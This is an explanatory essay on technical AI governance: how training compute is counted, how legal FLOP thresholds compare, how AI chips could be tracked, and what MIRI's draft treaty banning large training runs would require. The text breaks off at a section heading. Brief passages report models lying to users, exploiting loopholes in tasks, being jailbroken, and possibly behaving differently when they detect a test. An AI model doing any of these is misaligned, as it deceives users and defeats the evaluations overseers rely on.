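# Technical AI governance research: the work that restrictions on AI need even if alignment fails

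## The argument that only policy can help, and what a ban would have to check

Technical AI governance research is scientific and engineering work that mainly serves to make it possible to design, check or enforce rules about artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers estimate how much computation went into a model, track specialised chips from factory to data centre, design devices that report what those chips are doing, and test what finished models can do. They draw on computer science, hardware engineering, cryptography and statistics. Legislators, regulators, treaty negotiators and inspectors use the results.

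Technical AI governance lies between two better-known fields. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. AI policy work involves drafting laws and treaties and seeking support for them. People who fear very capable AI often see a choice between these two, and some have concluded that alignment is hopeless and all effort should go to policy. How far that conclusion holds depends on how much technical work a serious policy would need. A ban on training powerful models is the clearest test because it is the most demanding policy under discussion.

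### The futility argument

In steps, the case for abandoning technical work runs like this:

1. Alignment is too hard for researchers to solve before someone builds an AI system that needs it.
2. Technical work reduces the danger from AI only by helping to solve alignment.
3. Technical work will therefore achieve almost nothing, and whatever benefit remains lies in policy.

If nobody can solve alignment in time, and technical work has no other use, then technical work is close to futile. But the claim that only policy can help is true only if policy can do some good without technical work.

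The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, holds a strong form of the pessimistic view of alignment. After working mainly on alignment for most of its more than twenty years, it announced in January 2024 that its priority would now be policy and communication. On its *Research* page, MIRI explains that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone too slowly, and that it now thought such research "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" to prevent a catastrophe. Its leaders thought policy was more likely to work than any other plan, though they did not claim it would probably succeed. The public's response in 2023 to ChatGPT and to warnings about extinction had made them a little less pessimistic about governments.

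*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons in brief. An automated process sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside a modern AI model, and engineers can neither interpret those numbers with confidence nor adjust them to give the model a particular goal. Developers' best efforts have not solved easier problems of the same kind, such as users finding prompts that get round a model's restrictions, or models exploiting loopholes in their tasks and lying to users. On this view, the hardest problems will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Scher and colleagues present these points as intuition, not as a full defence, which seems right. The survey evidence they cite supports worry more than despair. In 2023, 38% of respondents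 from leading AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, given AI that outperforms humans at every task. Someone who gives that estimate can still think alignment research is worth doing.

MIRI does not accept the other half of the argument. It has largely given up on solving alignment in time, but it still does technical work to support policy. It lists technical governance ahead of alignment among its research areas, and it employs a Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and his co-authors. Its change of course in 2024 already included a fallback in case governments would not agree to a halt. This was an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later.

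People seldom argue directly for the assumption that technical work helps only through alignment. They tend to make it without noticing, when they use "technical work" and "alignment research" interchangeably.

### Technical work that serves rules

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) define the missing category, technical AI governance, as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They use "governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. They distinguish the field from safety and alignment research because it does not aim to make AI systems themselves safer.

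They describe three uses for technical work. It can identify a need for rules. For example, someone who follows progress in video generation can warn of convincing fakes before they spread. It can inform a choice between rules, because whether compulsory registration is better than compulsory disclosure may depend on technical details. It can also enhance the available rules. Better ways of testing a model without the developer's internal files would let independent auditors enforce safety requirements that they cannot enforce well today.

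American export controls are a small example of a rule weakened by the lack of such work. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, using technical specifications to define which chips were covered. Nvidia, a chip designer, then sold a model called the A800 that complied with the rule but could still run complex AI work. It was a top seller in China until regulators revised the specifications a year later. Reuel and colleagues treat this as a probable loophole in the choice of measurements. A better account of which chip properties matter for training might have closed it, but progress on alignment would not have.

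Their map of the field has two axes. One lists six capacities that a governing body may need: to assess AI systems, gain access to them, verify claims about them, secure them against theft or tampering, turn principles into concrete procedures, and monitor the wider development of the technology. The other lists four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. (Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware that performs it.) The first four capacities apply to each target separately, which makes sixteen combinations, while the last two each apply across all the targets.

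For a ban on large training runs, the combinations that involve compute matter most. Assessing compute means identifying which chips and clusters suit AI training and distinguishing training jobs from other work. Verifying it means confirming where a chip is and what it has computed. Securing it means building hardware that resists tampering and can enforce limits on its own use.

Reuel and colleagues also warn that many of the tools are speculative, and they do not claim that engineers can build them all. They add that a device that lets a regulator see into a company's data centre could also let a government watch people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes. Their catalogue overlaps with safety research, since it includes models that resist harmful modification, methods for making a model forget what it has learned, and the study of a model's internals to understand its abilities,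 and alignment researchers work on similar problems. Each tool therefore needs checking separately, because its purpose alone does not show whether anyone can build it without progress in alignment.

### Models, chips and data centres

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Pre-training is the long first stage, which uses very large collections of data. Post-training is any later stage that adjusts the same model, for instance to make it follow instructions or write better code. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, without changing its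 weights.

All of this consists of arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step, such as one multiplication. A number of FLOP is a total, like the length of a journey, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, like speed. The difference matters for law because a slow machine can stay under a limit on FLOP/s and still exceed a limit on total FLOP if it runs for long enough.

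Hardware is commonly measured against Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work that performs up to 989 trillion FLOP/s on numbers in a 16-bit format. That is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same computing power as one H100. One H100 at full speed would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers connect thousands of chips in a data centre, a building with the power supply, cooling and cabling to run them together.

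The cabling between chips could help an inspector distinguish training from inference. Chips must constantly exchange intermediate results during training, but with the methods of 2025, inference needs far less traffic between them.

Chips attract regulators because they are physical, costly and hard to make, while software is easy to copy. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Two or three firms make most of the specialized memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues note that China has its own emerging supply chain, but they still think chip production is easy to monitor.

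### What MIRI's draft would forbid

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for a ban, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. No government has adopted it, and they acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They present its numbers as best guesses, open to revision. The ban is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China, each with a veto, would lead the coalition of member states, and a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect sites and propose changes to the limits.

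The draft forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which here includes all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models are already public, so nobody can recall them, and a treaty can at most prevent large modifications.

Training runs above 10²² FLOP but within these limits need permission. The developer must first report the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can then ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages and order a pause if it objects to what it finds. Anyone may train freely below 10²² FLOP.

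Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must also be kept in a declared facility under monitoring. Large data centres may stay where they are, in private hands, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Member states get 120 days to locate and consolidate the clusters and to submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, about the scale of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule affects almost no private individuals.

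The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using an 8-bit number format and running at half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could thus start a run that should have been reported, but could hardly finish a forbidden one. The hardware limit works less well for post-training. On the same assumptions, 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and a determined group could easily wait that long. The limit therefore doesn't prevent that amount of post-training, though how much harm anyone could do with it is a separate question.

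MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly rather than compute, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Before training starts, a developer can estimate the compute it will use and an inspector can limit it. Compute is only a proxy for capabilities, though. Researchers can predict how a model's error at guessing text falls as training compute rises, but they have no dependable way to infer the model's abilities from that error. The prediction also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, and both have been improving fast. MIRI accordingly describes the choice of 10²⁴ as a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, is too little for superintelligence.

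For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier at the start of 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit would therefore have stopped training at a scale that many developers had already reached, where a run cost about a million dollars. MIRI set the limit low partly to leave a margin, but that margin would shrink quickly as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and MIRI suspects that the recent pace is much faster. Even at the slower rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of 9×10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

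The same trend weakens the hardware rule. After three years, less than one H100 would have the same effect as the original 16. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research into better training algorithms and better chips, which they call regrettable but necessary. Without these restrictions, they argue, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring them may be infeasible and would certainly be wrong.

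One reader of MIRI's explanation took this worry to its extreme, suggesting that 10²⁰ FLOP, a little over a day of computation on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence. If so, nobody could enforce a limit low enough to matter. No one can currently rule this out. Every proposal that works through hardware depends on dangerous training remaining large enough to detect.

### How the rival limits compare

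Other proposals set very different limits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI and found that four name specific limits. These are MIRI's draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. The conversions into H100s use the chip's 16-bit speed. The last column shows how many chips would complete a forbidden training run in a year, under the assumptions in MIRI's draft (8-bit numbers, half of theoretical speed).

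| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above | Computing speed forbidden above | H100s that reach the training ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | no limit given | about 32 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given | about 320 |
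| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | about 32,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | about 32,000 |

The strictest ban sets its limit at 32 H100s and the loosest at 32,000. Inspectors enforcing the strictest would have to look for something the size of a cupboard, since 32 H100s fit into four ordinary servers, whereas 32,000 need an industrial site with the electricity supply of a small town. The higher limit makes violations harder to hide, but it allows stronger models, with up to 250 times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1.

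The thresholds in existing law fall between the extremes, though they trigger duties rather than a ban on training. Another reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that the European Union's AI Act singles out models from 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 from 10²⁶, so MIRI would ban training models that regulators do not yet count as frontier AI. The reader suspected that regulators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility. MIRI replied that it had focused on the safety analysis. It gave little weight to ease of monitoring and conceded that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

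### Three tasks for an enforcer

Whatever number is chosen, someone has to enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. From this they derive three tasks, which MIRI's draft already treats separately: bringing newly made chips under monitoring, finding undeclared existing chips, and preventing violations at the monitored sites.

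The draft's plan for new chips relies on there being few factories. Monitors would follow each AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and sale until it reached a declared facility, and production would stop wherever they could not do this. They would need to distinguish AI chips from others made with similar processes, such as smartphone chips. Scher and colleagues expect little difficulty with this at present, because AI chips have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because a chip lasts a few years, whereas a country that joined, built factories and then left could keep making chips for many years.

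Finding existing chips is a different problem, because inspectors must look for chips that may not exist. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that the old ones will still matter, because the danger depends on whether the absolute number of unmonitored chips is enough for a forbidden run, not on their share of the world total. Voluntary declarations would not settle the matter, since the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, well above the draft's own limit of 16. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly think that finding existing chips will be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

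At a monitored site, inspectors can see the chips but have to work out what they are being used for. This is hard because a training run can cross the compute limits quickly. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 17 minutes and the threshold for an outright ban in 28 hours. Monthly visits would catch nothing that the operator wanted to hide. The draft therefore calls for continuous verification through some combination of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and repeat runs of the jobs that the operator has declared. Because the operator would keep running existing AI services for customers, the method also has to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training without exposing private data or military secrets.

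The tasks depend on each other. If every new chip enters monitoring, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start. If that search fails, inspectors can monitor only the chips that owners chose to disclose. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten found fewer types of measures for detecting hidden chips (eight) than for controlling new chips (eleven) or preventing violations at monitored sites (fifteen). They do not urge researchers to shift to detection, because progress there may be harder to make. They also do not examine whether the United States and China could check each other's domestic enforcement, what legal and commercial obstacles would arise, or whether consumer graphics cards could be used in a violation.

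Scher and colleagues, who think alignment is not on track, describe research on verification as nascent and expect that chip owners could bypass remote monitoring with current technology. Their draft treaty therefore makes technical research an obligation. The Coalition Technical Body must lead the engineering of better ways to monitor chips, and member states must support it.

They also include a fallback that does not need it. Where inspectors cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise count on complete shutdown, and a halt to chip production, as the last resort. Neither approach needs much new technology once inspectors know where the chips are. But a ban on dangerous training then becomes a ban on running AI chips at all, which would take away services people already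 use and be much harder for governments to accept.

This gives two questions to ask about any proposed mechanism. The first is which rule fails without it. The case for the mechanism is stronger if the rule would become unenforceable than if it would survive in a blunter and more expensive form. The second is whether the mechanism needs progress in alignment. Counting the chips a factory produces does not need it. A test of whether a model could do something dangerous may need it, if the model might behave differently when it detects the test.

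## Counting the compute behind a model

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can constrain a developer only if the developer and an inspector would calculate roughly the same total for the same training run. Developers and inspectors can't read this total directly off a chip, so they estimate it from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding which computation to count is harder, and knowing what can be inferred from the total about the finished model is harder still.

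### Two estimates of the same run

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense transformer, the standard design, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Making a prediction costs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about four more. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly:

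C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. The amount of data matters as much as the size of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3×10²³ FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Another example, a model six times larger, took only 7.5×10²² FLOP because it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

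The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passages a model reads, but the omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares the formula's result for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, with the 4.06×10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Some newer models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, so P should include only the active parameters for these models.

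The second estimate starts from the chips:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, L the length of the run in seconds, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

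An H100 with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40% performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days. A developer would need 29 days with 1,000 chips, or about five years with 16.

MIRI's draft gives two years for the same 16 chips because it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers reaches the same legal limit sooner.

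The two estimates agree fairly well. For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware estimate, because it works for any training method and reveals less about a company's designs, but they would require developers to report both. A developer can also calculate either figure in advance. Erben and colleagues say a company knows with high confidence how much compute a run will use once it has committed the chips, up to two weeks before training starts.

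None of this protects against a developer who lies consistently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined regimes in three jurisdictions. All of them rely on self-reported figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. Utilisation is the easiest figure to misreport. A company that ran 1,000 H100s for 58 days at 40% utilisation used 2×10²⁴ FLOP, but it could plausibly claim 20% and report half that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among its open research problems a method for estimating the best utilisation that a given job could achieve on a given cluster. With it, an inspector could at least put an upper bound on the compute used before the harder job of checking the operator's logs.

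### What belongs in the total

Both formulas are easiest to apply to one long training run on a fixed body of text. Developers now do much more than that, and a legal definition must specify which additional steps count. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its recitals include activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as generally covering all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

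Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test that counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. The table compares the two approaches.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | counted | counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | counted, including discarded samples | counted only if the data depend on the model's current state |
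| Training a larger model for a smaller one to imitate | not counted | not counted |
| Training existing models that a developer combines into a new one | all counted | depends on the method; for some, only the largest |
| Failed and exploratory runs | not counted | not counted |
| Answering users after release | not counted | not counted |

The choice of what to count can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. A definition that covered only the learning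 step would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Their test includes the attempts, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data should have the same effect. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

Distillation is a more serious gap. A developer trains a large model, then uses a fraction of the compute to train a smaller one to imitate its outputs. The European Commission doesn't count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. That is reasonable when the large model is itself subject to the law, because its developer has already had to count that compute. It works less well when the large model predates the law or comes from a country the law doesn't cover, since a new model could then inherit much of the large model's ability while its own total stays low.

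Combining models raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a single mixture of experts. On the Commission's reading, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model, which here gives 10²⁵, because they doubt that joining models creates many new abilities. They concede that developers might exploit this default to hide compute, and that regulators would then have to reconsider it.

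Both approaches leave out failed and exploratory runs because these affect the final model only through what people learned from them. This seems a sensible way to limit paperwork under a law that requires safety tests, but it is a larger concession under a ban, because a laboratory could run many small experiments, each within the limits, and apply everything it learned to one unusually efficient run. MIRI's draft addresses this through separate restrictions on research.

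The total leaves out compute used after release. Many models give better answers if they can reason at length or choose among several attempts, so a developer can make up for some missing training with more inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU Act, the revoked American executive order on AI and the British government's emerging code of practice all attach duties to training compute and don't mention inference. The paper suggests, without measuring it, that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses inference heavily. A hundredfold gap would be enough to make most thresholds ineffective.

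No definition of training compute is likely to last. Erben and colleagues warn that any wording encourages developers to design training methods that technically comply but avoid the intended count. They also expect some companies to move to continuous training, which has no final run to measure. They think regulators will have to reassess the definition often, which requires people who understand current training methods.

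### Thresholds in current law

The EU has the most developed system. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

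These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment to the Act in July 2026 postponed many rules on high-risk uses of AI, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

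In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A later administration revoked the order. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The definition includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data or distillation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ operations, and Illinois's SB 315 also uses a compute threshold.

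These laws use compute to decide which developers must do more, such as publish a safety plan or test a model, but none of them forbids a training run. If the count is wrong, a developer does some unnecessary work or a regulator misses some information. Under a ban, the same error would determine whether a run was legal.

### Why a fixed limit drifts

A fixed limit takes no account of algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same ability from less and less compute. If the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

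t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(g)

If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, it would need only 10²⁴ after 4.2 years at the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues assumed. Other recent estimates of the annual improvement are higher. At about sixfold, the same drop would take 2.6 years, and at sixteenfold or more, it would take 20 months or less.

At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s, and 10²⁴ FLOP takes 29 days on 1,000. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find, but are unsure about one with 1,000. The project that inspectors have to look for shrinks from the larger size to the smaller in under two years on the fastest of these estimates, and in just over four on the slowest.

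The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. A figure based on how well models predict text leaves out most of the gains from post-training, while one based on test scores includes them. Erben and colleagues add that experiments at the scale of the largest models are too expensive for most outsiders, and that breakthroughs in efficiency tend to come suddenly. Efficiency might improve more slowly under a ban, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. And if some of today's gains come from training small models on the outputs of ever stronger ones, those gains should fade once nobody builds stronger models. Nobody has good evidence on how much slower progress would be.

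Drift of this size makes the accuracy of the count look less important. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they make up a 30% difference in about three months. Keeping the limit current would help a regulator more than making the count exact.

Regulators can update a limit, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so more and more models cross any fixed threshold. Their projections of how many would pass 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, which suggests the data are poor. They therefore recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, but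 the EU has not raised it.

A ban would have to lower its limit over time, because it aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger and the compute needed to reach that level is falling. If efficiency improves threefold a year, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to 10²³ in a little over two years. If it improves sixteenfold a year, the limit would have to drop that far in ten months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which also proposes a ban, argues that regulators need the power to revise thresholds quickly. That would be hard in a treaty, because each reduction outlaws work that members were doing legally the year before, and MIRI's draft gives both the United States and China a veto.

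### How much compute says about danger

One reason to use compute is that, across the 231 language models that Erben and colleagues cite, those built with more of it are generally better at predicting text. More compute is also associated with higher average scores across many tests. But it is a much weaker predictor of any single skill, and rules about dangerous AI tend to concern particular skills, such as helping someone build a weapon.

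Recent models have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, its earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training. A company can therefore release a clearly better model while its training total goes down, and a regulator who looked only at the totals would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. The finding does not show that scale has stopped mattering, since Epoch expected later models to return to larger training runs.

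Post-training explains much of this. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, which gained much of its reasoning ability through post-training, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total. Even a little post-training compute can have a large effect. In one experiment they describe, researchers used about 2% more compute to raise a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%. Small models improved this way still seem to lack the broad reasoning of large ones. That is somewhat reassuring for regulators, but less so if the narrow skill is itself dangerous.

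*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three positions on compute thresholds in the literature: that they are useful if regulators design them well, that regulators should avoid them because they are poor proxies for risk, and that they may work in combination with measures more closely tied to risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, took the second position in 2024, arguing that the link between compute and capability is unstable, that smaller models often beat larger ones, and that neither the American nor the European threshold has a clear scientific basis.

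In the best-known defence, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but argue that it is still the most suitable first filter, because it tracks capability to some degree, a developer can calculate it before training, and outsiders can check it. They propose that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, including tests of the model, and that the results should decide what the developer has to do. Heim also co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which gives Hooker a similar answer, that the EU can designate a small model on other grounds if it turns out to be dangerous.

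This defence seems right for the laws now in force. It is acceptable for a filter to miss some models that deserve attention and stop others that don't, because a second look follows. Ansari, a critic of thresholds, reaches much the same view, calling them necessary but not sufficient. But the defence doesn't apply to a ban, where the limit alone determines which models may be trained. A dangerous model below the limit would be legal to train, and it would already exist by the time anyone could test it.

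A ban based on compute alone would also catch models that few people worry about. The European Commission lists systems trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that do not count as general-purpose models, including ones that only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather.

Supporters of a ban can answer that there is no better measure than compute, because capability tests come too late and, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. Supporters can also set the compute limit very low, as MIRI does, but the margin this leaves has to cover gains from clever post-training and heavy use of inference as well as from algorithmic progress.

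### What a ban needs from the count

No one can enforce the training limits in the proposals for a ban, or the thresholds in current law, without some way of counting compute. But a crude count needs almost no research. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can assume that they worked at full speed throughout, which gives the maximum compute the operator could have used. On that assumption, one H100 using 16-bit numbers would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11,600 days, while a realistic estimate is 29,000 days. Honest developers would therefore lose more than half of the compute the limit was meant to permit, which is a substantial loss but one that a government that wanted a ban could accept.

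Keeping the limit at the right level is harder. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model was trained with less compute than the limit does not show that the limit addresses the danger. Someone has to measure how fast algorithms improve, work out what post-training and inference can add, and revise both the limit and the definition behind it. Erben and colleagues suggest that enforcement authorities might pay for their own experiments, removing one technique at a time from a training method to see how much each contributes. This work would be expensive, and under a ban it would also be awkward, because a study that identifies the most efficient way to train a model would help anyone who wants to break the rules. Without it, the limit could still be enforced but would gradually stop protecting people as training methods improved.

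None of this requires progress in alignment. The formulas are the same however a model would behave, and an inspector can count chips and hours without the model's cooperation. Choosing the limit does require forecasting what models will be able to do, which is difficult, but it doesn't require knowing their aims. This is partly why compute limits appeal to people who expect alignment to fail. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal agreement might instead permit a system only once its developer had made a convincing case that it was safe. They use limits on pre-training compute as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say how such a case would work.

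## Tracking chips and finding undeclared ones

Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. If a country declares 90 data centres and hides another, a ban can fail even if the count for the 90 is perfect. An enforcer can guard against this by tracking every chip from the factory or by searching for undeclared sites. Tracking new chips looks feasible because very few companies can make them. Searching is much harder, especially for smaller sites.

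### From lithography machine to data centre

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML's machines use. Chip factories (fabs), above all TSMC's, use these machines to make the processors. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that deliver data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Three firms make this memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the packaging method used for leading AI chips, and that no alternative matches its scale or its share of working chips.

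After packaging, chips go to many server manufacturers, whose servers typically hold eight AI chips each, and then to the far larger number of organisations that run data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts (MW), enough for about 100 H100s. A registry that started at the packaging plants would need honest reports from only a handful of organisations, rather than the thousands it would need if it started with data centres. The memory makers' sales records could be used to check these reports, since a plant that packaged undeclared chips would also have to buy memory for them.

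This concentration may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that China is trying to build its own chip industry and that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200s the United States lets them buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind, though he speaks for the government that restricts the sales. A registry without Chinese participation would miss chips made in Chinese fabs.

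A secret chip factory is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide a factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If a violation came to need much less compute, simpler factories might be enough, and these would be easier to hide. Even then, they expect a secret factory to be easier to find than a secret data centre capable of the same violation. They suggest that inspectors also track chip-making equipment, as MIRI's draft already requires.

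### How a registry follows a chip

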